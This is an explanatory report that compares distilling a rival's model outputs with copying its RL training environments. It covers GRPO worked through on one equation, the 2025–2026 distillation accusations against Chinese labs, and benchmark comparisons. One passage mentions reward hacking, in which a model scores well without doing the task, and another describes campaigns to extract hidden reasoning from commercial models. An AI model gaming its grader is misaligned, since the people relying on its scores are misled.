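# Distilling a rival's model outputs versus copying its training environments as routes to reasoning ability

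## What exactly is copied in each case, and how does it teach a model to reason?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of general text. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and work through hard problems. Some developers, including Thinking Machines Lab in *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), treat training on domain knowledge such as code or medicine as a separate middle stage, but post-training in the broad sense includes it.

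A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace can run to thousands of tokens of trial steps, checks and fresh starts. Most commercial providers hide the trace and show customers a shortened version, called a reasoning summary.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, name two main methods of giving a model reasoning ability. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A copier (a lab that tries to acquire another lab's reasoning ability, lawfully or not) can get these outputs from a competitor's public service, as any customer can. Reinforcement learning, or RL, has a model attempt tasks and makes its successful attempts more likely. To copy this method, the copier needs the competitor's tasks and the automatic graders that scored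 the attempts, but not the outputs of the competitor's model.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the terms of most commercial services forbid customers to train competing models on the services' outputs. Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission to build a competing model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was accused of this in 2025.

### A problem with a trap in it

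One mathematics problem can illustrate both routes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, prints part of a trace on this question: if $a > 1$, what is the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$? Setting $a = 3$ makes the problem easy to check by hand.

Squaring twice turns the equation into $x^4 - 6x^2 - x + 6 = 0$, which has four real roots: 1, −2, and about 2.30 and −1.30. They add up to 0. But squaring can introduce false roots, and only $x = 1$ satisfies the original equation, since $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}} = 1$. So the right answer is 1, and a solver that skips the check will naturally answer 0.

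In the printed trace, the model reaches the fourth-degree equation (for general $a$), stops, writes "wait" several times, and returns to the first line to recheck each step. A model that reliably does this kind of checking after squaring will get the problem right. The two routes teach this habit in very different ways.

### Distillation: the teacher's text is the target

The copier sends the problem to the teacher and stores what comes back. It then applies supervised fine-tuning, which means training the student to reproduce the stored text token by token. Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the teacher's text, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student computes with its current parameters $\theta$. The quantity that training pushes down is the token-level cross-entropy loss:

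$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the student is given the problem and the teacher's text so far ($y_{<t}$), and the loss is large if the student gave a low probability to the teacher's next token. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, explains that the usual procedure masks the prompt tokens, so the sum covers only the response and the student learns to answer questions rather than write them.

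Suppose the teacher has just written the fourth-degree equation, and its next word is "But", as in "But squaring may have added false roots". The student would have written "So", as in "So the sum is 0", and gives "But" a probability of only 2%. That token adds $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss. The student already gave 90% to a plus sign a few tokens later, so that token adds only about 0.1. Training raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to one minus its current probability, which is 0.98 for "But" and 0.10 for the plus sign. The student therefore learns most from the tokens where it would have written something else. Over many thousands of such traces, it comes to write "But" after squaring. Each later token depends on the text before it, so a student that has written out the four candidates and tested them is far more likely to end on 1.

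The formula has no term for whether the teacher's answer is correct. If the teacher's trace had ended on 0, the loss would have pushed the student towards 0 just as strongly. Anyone distilling a model therefore either trusts the teacher or filters its text some other way.

Lu stresses a second gap, which is that the student practises only on the teacher's partial solutions, never on its own. A teacher that rarely makes algebra mistakes will rarely show how to recover from one, and a weaker student that makes an early mistake drifts further and further from anything it saw in training. The student may also pick up the teacher's style and confidence while remaining less accurate, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, usually only targeted tests reveal the difference.

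### Why a closed service yields text and not probabilities

The teacher's text is not the richest thing that a student could learn from. Before it wrote "But", the teacher computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 70% for "But", 25% for "Check", and the remaining 5% spread over everything else. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, a study of machine translation, set out the loss that uses all of this. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the vocabulary, it is

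$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

To compute the inner sum, the copier needs the value of $q$ for every entry of the vocabulary at every position. Someone who has downloaded the teacher's parameters can get these values by running the model, though the sum has to be adjusted first if the two models split text into tokens differently. A closed model runs on its owner's servers and returns only the text it generates. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains its choice of method by noting that this rules out distillation on the probabilities. The remaining option is to treat the token that the teacher wrote as if it had probability 1 and all others 0. The inner sum then reduces to a single term, which gives the first loss again. Kim and Rush called training on the teacher's generated text sequence-level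 distillation, and it is still the standard method for closed models.

A copier who gets only the rival's text, without the probabilities behind it, should learn less from each example, but how much less is unclear. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) reports an early measurement, using a speech-recognition model trained on 3% of its usual data. The model classified 44.5% of test frames correctly when trained on ordinary labels and 57.0% when trained on a teacher's full probabilities, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data. The size of that gap is weak evidence for the present case, because the ordinary labels did not come from a teacher and a 2015 speech model is very different from a student that learns from reasoning traces.

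Lu notes that text sampled from the teacher is an unbiased estimate of its distribution, so training on enough of it aims at the same objective as training on the probabilities. A lab that withholds the probabilities therefore increases the number of samples a copier needs, but doesn't change what the copying converges on. If the lab withholds the reasoning trace, however, the copier cannot train on it, because it has no tokens on which to compute a loss.

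### What an environment consists of

The other route starts from the tasks. Barber and Denain, writing in Gradient Updates, a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at leading labs, newer labs and the start-ups that build training tasks. They found the vocabulary unsettled. Some in the trade use "environment" for the simulated setting alone and "task" for the instruction together with its grader, while older RL usage puts everything under "environment". In the inclusive sense an environment has four parts, and the equation makes an unusually bare one:

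| Part | The equation | A software bug | A spreadsheet job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Find the sum of the real solutions | Fix the bug | Make a pivot table of revenue by region |
| Starting state | Nothing beyond the prompt | A code repository at one particular version, with failing tests | A spreadsheet program holding the raw data |
| Tools | None | An operating system in which to read, edit and run code | Clicking and typing |
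| Grader | Compares the final answer with 1 | Runs the tests | Compares the result with a reference solution |

The software and spreadsheet columns follow examples from Barber and Denain. These environments often ship as a container, a packaged copy of the files and programs the task needs.

Graders come in several kinds. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used fixed rules. The model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer, and code had to pass prepared test cases. A second rule, weighted equally, rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning between designated markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as a grader for these tasks because, in large-scale RL, such graders had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task. A rule can also fail by misreading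 a correct answer. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addressed this by having a language model reword problems so that every answer was a whole number, which produced a set of 17,000 problems whose answers a simple program can check.

For the equation, the copier gets only one sentence and the number 1, with nothing about squaring, false roots or checking.

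### How a right-or-wrong mark becomes a lesson

What turns so little into a lesson is repetition. The model attempts the same problem several times (each complete attempt is a rollout), the grader marks every attempt, and the training rule compares the attempts with one another. The most common rule of this type is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt was likely to do. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as its yardstick. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

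$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and training raises or lowers the probability of every token in attempt $i$ in proportion to $A_i$. (The full objective also limits how much a single update gains from moving a token's probability, and the original version adds a penalty for straying from a reference model, which *DAPO* leaves out.)

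For example, the model might attempt the equation eight times. In two attempts, it tests the candidate roots and answers 1. In three, it adds up all four roots and answers 0. In another two, it keeps only the whole-number roots and answers −1, and in the last, it keeps only the positive roots and answers 3.30. The two attempts that answer 1 each get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

- The mean is $2/8 = 0.25$.
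- The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433.
- Each correct attempt gets the advantage $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$.
- Each wrong attempt gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

Some statistical software divides by seven instead of eight in the second step, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *DAPO* gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but the results are the same because the subtraction and division cancel any such shift or rescaling of the rewards.

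The marks are crude, because all six failures get the same −0.58 whichever mistake they made, and that number applies equally to the faulty last line and to the flawless algebra above it. Lu's main complaint against RL is that the model learns that an answer was wrong but not where it went wrong. But the advantages in a group add up to zero ($2 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.58 = 0$, up to rounding), so if all eight attempts begin with the same lines of squaring, the upward and downward pushes on those lines cancel. The cancellation is exact when the attempts are equally long. The pushes don't cancel on whatever the two good attempts contain and the six bad ones lack, which here is the check. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general result for right-or-wrong rewards: the update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average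 correct one, and the standard deviation of the rewards scales its size. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, that deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so it is largest when half the attempts succeed.

One group of attempts barely changes the model. To train R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by RL alone with no example traces, DeepSeek used 32 problems with 16 attempts each at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's pass@1 (its chance of solving a problem in one attempt) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them, although the model had no example traces to copy it from. A model that starts at 15.6% already produces some good attempts, and GRPO can amplify these only after they appear in the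 samples.

### Eight failures

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and each numerator is $0 - 0 = 0$. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. Working implementations, such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025), add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage 0 for every attempt. The eight long attempts therefore leave the model's parameters unchanged. Eight successes have the same effect, so *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both successes and failures.

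This is common. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Its pass@8 on that problem is therefore 34%, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the same reasoning to the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would teach nothing, because the attempts were all right or all wrong. Larger groups help, but only on problems the model sometimes solves. With 64 attempts, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance that every attempt at the 5% problem fails drops to about 4%.

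Distillation can train the student even on a problem it could never have solved alone, because a teacher's trace on the equation produces a loss at every token to which the student assigns low probability.

### What the copier is left with

Distilling gives the copier a fixed collection of demonstrations, which are problems paired with text written by the rival's model, the teacher. The copier can train as many students on them as it likes, but each student has less left to learn as its probabilities approach the teacher's wording. The collection also contains nothing about the particular mistakes that next year's model will make. Fresh demonstrations have to come from the teacher, for as long as the provider allows access. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* shows how useful continuing access can be. Its method has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite the faulty steps of small models that had failed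 at tasks on simulated websites, so it needs an environment as well as a live teacher.

A copier with environments has no examples of good reasoning, but it can produce new training signal for any model it owns, because the attempts come from the model being trained and the advantages compare those attempts with one another. *DAPO* first used its 17,000 problems to train Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) used the same problems to train two smaller models from the newer Qwen3 family, and nobody had to write new solutions. The training signal from a set of problems is limited, since a model learns as little from a problem it always solves as from one it never solves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested moving on to harder tasks at a success rate of around 70%.

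Environments can also be used to produce demonstrations. A lab can save the attempts that passed the grader and fine-tune on them, as some of the labs in Barber and Denain's account do. How easily a demonstration can be turned into an environment depends on the subject. This takes almost no work for a mathematics problem, because the demonstration already includes the question and a final answer, which are all the environment needs if the answer is right. It fails for the software bug because, although the teacher's transcript may show every command and the finished repair, the copier would still have to rebuild the repository, the operating system and the tests before its own model could attempt the task.

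## What have DeepSeek and other labs been accused of, and how good is the evidence?

A provider can count the requests made to its model, read the prompts and look up who paid for each account, so it can build a strong case that a particular lab queried the model heavily. It usually can't see what the lab did with the answers. If the lab did train on them, they might have improved its own model a great deal or hardly at all. Public accusations since January 2025 have mixed claims about querying, training and benefit, although the strength of the evidence varies a lot between them.

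### The first claims about R1

OpenAI previewed o1, the best-known early reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within days David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he didn't describe that evidence. OpenAI also declined to give details about DeepSeek, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, though a spokesperson said that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were looking into the matter.

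OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected o1's reasoning traces as a customer. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step answers o1 did show could be enough to help train a rival. At least one group in China tried something like this. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters document review carried by The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

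But a finished answer to the square-root equation would present the check for false roots as one step, without the hesitation and rechecking that attracted attention in R1's traces. Training on o1's visible answers would explain neat solutions better than it would explain this habit.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the base model (the network before post-training) had learned from the web, including whatever AI-generated text was there.

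*DeepSeek-R1* gives more detail. It states that the team built the base model's training data from ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. It also describes the source of R1's first reasoning examples. R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, wrote many traces. The team kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and then human annotators and DeepSeek's own V3 model rewrote them in a more natural style.

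A popular piece of outside evidence is that some Chinese models misidentify themselves. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a study by Sunbowen Lee and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 described itself as "created by OpenAI" and that Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, the model family of the American lab Anthropic. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a model could pick up such a mistake either from deliberate distillation or from web pages where people had pasted a chatbot's answers. The foundation also cites Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark would be stronger evidence than a wrong name, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the marks and the test that found them.

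DeepSeek's denial, as Scientific American reports it, covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It doesn't cover ordinary chat examples, examples from other companies' models, or the use of a rival's model to grade R1's attempts. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can check the denial.

Still, the denial is plausible. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggest DeepSeek's recipe is good enough without OpenAI's examples. Replication is the best kind of evidence available, because other labs can run the recipe themselves.

 

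DeepSeek's own scores support the same conclusion. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero, so copied traces could have added little to that score. The later stages mattered far more for general usefulness. On ArenaHard, which tests how well a model answers difficult user requests, the score rose from 53.6 to 92.3. A rival's demonstrations could have helped with that, and the denial does not rule it out.

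### February 2026: accounts and traffic

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions by using third-party services that masked where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Just Security quotes the memo as saying that the code was written to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways".

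The claim that this was "for distillation" is an inference. Most businesses that build on a language model query it with code, so automation alone is weak evidence of the purpose, although the effort to hide the source is more suspicious. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, went well beyond these observations when he said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

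Eleven days later, Anthropic made a similar accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic outlines how it identified each lab. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through request metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If Anthropic's description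 is accurate, this is good evidence about who sent the requests, but the post contains none of the underlying records.

The content of the requests is evidence of their purpose. DeepSeek asked for written-out reasoning and for scores based on a rubric, which are more useful for training a model than for running a business. It also asked for politically safe versions of answers about dissidents and party leaders. The timing of MiniMax's requests is weaker evidence. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but an ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model.

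### The larger numbers of summer 2026

Anthropic's next public charge concerned Alibaba. In a letter of 10 June to two senior senators, which Euronext describes, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Then, in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the totals sharply:

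| Lab | Period of the activity | Exchanges with Claude | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | September |
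| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | September |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the rows would count some exchanges twice. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the February and June figures are allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified. The September figures are also unverified allegations from the provider.

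An exchange also doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own models' work. It says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges. Most of Zhipu's traffic was for cleaning up text it had already collected. Attributing exchanges by account is also imprecise, since some of the accounts that Anthropic assigns to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

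On the other hand, Anthropic could see more of the training itself than in February. It says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could see at least part of the training work in the requests. It also alleges that Alibaba used harvested traces to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. These claims are much more specific than a report of many suspicious requests, but outsiders still can't check them, and they don't show how much the models improved.

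### The American agencies' advisory

The same month, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy.

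The passage on DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the twelve existed. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. They may mean later updates of R1 and V3, though they don't say so.

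The list also omits o1, the model at the centre of the original suspicion. The skills the agencies name include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, but not mathematics. They don't say how many requests DeepSeek made or how they know what it used the outputs for. They may have classified evidence, but the public text adds little evidence about how R1 learned to reason.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a more specific charge against Moonshot. They repeat a White House accusation from July, reported in a summary by the security vendor Aviatrix, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, and they write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September report does not corroborate the claim about Fable. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt on Fable that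 it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. The Moonshot traffic that Anthropic examined went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The government may have seen traffic that Anthropic did not, for example through a cloud company that also sells access to Claude.

### OpenAI's post on Moonshot

OpenAI was more careful about what it claimed in its post of 30 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. The activity began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July, and stopped by 28 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the effort, but it wasn't sure whether all the operators were a single actor.

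OpenAI called the campaign "consistent with adversarial distillation" and the attempts "not necessarily successful". It did not give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Independent researchers had reported related weaknesses, which OpenAI confirmed and repaired, so outside evidence supports the claim that such extraction was possible, but not the claim that Moonshot trained a model on the results. With about four requests per user, the observed campaign was also very small compared with the millions of exchanges Anthropic counted.

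### Denials, ordinary practice and the law

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Chinese officials discussed distillation with the US Commerce Department at meetings in Chengdu that month. According to a US official cited by The Straits Times, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, without committing to anything concrete.

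They are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. For a November 2026 report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found distillation throughout Chinese industry and research. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in several languages for smaller Qwen models.

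These documents are the strongest evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because the developers wrote many of the documents themselves. But the published projects that Reuters describes are modest, and a paper about multilingual training data doesn't confirm a secret campaign to copy Claude's reasoning.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes. OpenAI and Anthropic both have the usual contract terms against training competing models, though OpenAI's allow some exceptions. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February, Anthropic accused the labs of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, though Fortune (2026) described the charge as a violation of "corporate law". Anthropic also alleges that resellers used stolen payment cards and access keys, which can be a crime whatever the buyer does with the outputs.

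The American government wants stronger remedies. Bessent has threatened sanctions for covert distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against it in April 2026. That line is unclear enough that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator for guidance on it, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

### From many queries to a capable model

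The argument that these labs owe their progress to distillation often rests on the volume of data. For example, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges of February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. CNAS concludes that even a third of the tokens from the exchanges would exceed R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude.

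A third would in fact be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times the fine-tuning set. More importantly, DeepSeek's share was nowhere near a third. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total, and Lambert's estimate makes it possible to put a rough size on them:

- 150 to 400 billion tokens over 16 million exchanges is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.
- At that rate, 150,000 exchanges contain about 1.4 to 3.75 billion tokens.
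- This is 22% to 59% of R1's fine-tuning set, and at most about 0.025% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

Even these figures may be too high. Most of the 16 million exchanges came from MiniMax's work on coding and tool use, where conversations tend to be long, while a request to grade one answer can be short. Anthropic also doesn't date DeepSeek's exchanges, so they may be unrelated to R1, which was 13 months old when the post appeared.

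The February figure of 150,000 exchanges looks larger when measured in problems instead of tokens. DeepSeek lists about 146,000 prompts in R1's RL data, including 26,000 in mathematics, so 150,000 exchanges would be enough to get one Claude answer to each. R1's first reasoning examples numbered only in the thousands, so a lab could noticeably improve a particular skill with 150,000 well-chosen demonstrations. The exchanges would be less useful for grading, since they would cover under 3% of the roughly 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made in training. The figure is consistent with a lab topping up particular skills, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek's reasoning ability came mainly from Claude.

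At the same rate, the July figure of 12.1 million exchanges would contain 113 to 300 billion tokens, or 18 to 47 times R1's fine-tuning set, after only two weeks. Volume is no longer a reason for doubt, although an unknown part of this traffic served DeepSeek's customers, and successive requests in a long coding session repeat much of the same text. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A real benefit is therefore likely, but the evidence doesn't show how large it was.

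CNAS also argues that the labs are competent companies in a fierce market, and that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to spend so much effort on something that didn't work. This is a reasonable argument that distillation is worth the effort, but a poor one that it is the main source of the labs' ability, because companies also put effort into things that make their models only slightly better. The people Reuters interviewed disagree on this point. A US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

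Benchmark scores can't settle the disagreement. SCSP estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up came before the campaigns Anthropic has counted, but earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. A direct test would be to train the same Chinese base model with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that isolating the effect at full scale would take training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

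## On the same problems, do a stronger model's traces or reinforcement learning teach more?

Researchers have compared the two methods directly on small models. They train one copy of a base model on a stronger model's traces and another copy by RL, then give both the same tests. The two most relevant comparisons, from January 2025 and September 2026, had opposite results.

### DeepSeek's 32B comparison

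The older one is in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters (32B), and fine-tuned one copy on 800,000 examples from R1, going through them two or three times. It trained another copy by RL alone on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, with as many attempts per step as R1-Zero. The pass@1 scores were:

| Test | Trained on R1's text | RL alone | Gap |
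|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% | 25.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 17.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 7.1 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.7 |

DeepSeek concluded that RL on a smaller model takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. In its early experiments, RL on a 7B model and a 16B model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A separate run on a 7B model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%. In June 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* described distillation as cheaper than RL and notably more effective for small models, as if this were settled.

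DeepSeek's experiment is good evidence for the value of a strong teacher, but it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods because the two copies trained on different problems. R1's text also came from RL on a 671-billion-parameter model, so the experiment compared RL on a small model with imitation of a much larger model trained with RL. A weak RL recipe can't explain much of the gap, though, because the DAPO system later brought the same base model to only 50% on AIME 2024, still more than 20 points behind the distilled copy.

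### The same questions for both methods

Javaheri and colleagues removed the difference in problems. They trained eight base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, and used the same mathematics questions for both methods. Each distilled student saw one trace per question, once. The teacher was a Qwen2.5-14B model that had itself gone through RL, except that the smallest student learned from a 1.5B model. For students of up to 3B they also ran RL after distillation, but they lacked the computing power to do this for the larger ones. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was:

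| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | not run |
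| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

RL beat distillation for seven of the eight models. The margin was 28 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1 to 4.5 points for the other six, and the smallest margins depend on the choice of test. On MATH500, one of the three tests, the distilled Qwen2.5-3B beat its RL counterpart by 66.2% to 63.4%. Two of the tests, MATH500 and Minerva, draw on the same collection of competition problems, so their results aren't independent.

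The last column is the more useful result for a copier. Distillation followed by RL did best in all five cases. Its gain over RL alone was about 1 point or less for the three Qwen models, but 6 or 7 points for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2B. Those two could solve very little before training, so traces seem to have helped the weakest models most.

Equal questions don't mean equal practice, since the RL runs make many attempts at each question while the distilled student sees one trace. Javaheri and colleagues tried to close this gap by taking three or eight traces per question for the smallest model, and by going through the data up to five times. Neither helped much. Giving the teacher eight tries at each question and keeping one correct trace raised the 7B student from 80.1% to 80.7%, still short of the 82.2% from RL. (The same change apparently dropped the 1.5B student from 61.1% to 42.9%, which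 they don't explain.)

### The same two models in opposite order

DeepSeek's table largely reconciles the studies. On MATH-500, the kind of test that Javaheri and colleagues used, its distilled model led by only 2.7 points. Nearly all the large gaps were on AIME and in programming.

In an additional check, Javaheri and colleagues ran two published 32B models, one from DAPO and one distilled from R1, through their own tests. The DAPO model scored 93.6% and the distilled model 91.4%. On AIME 2024, however, the published scores for what appear to be the same two models are 50% for the DAPO model and 72.6% for the distilled one. Both were trained from Qwen2.5-32B, so which training method taught more depends on the problems used to test them.

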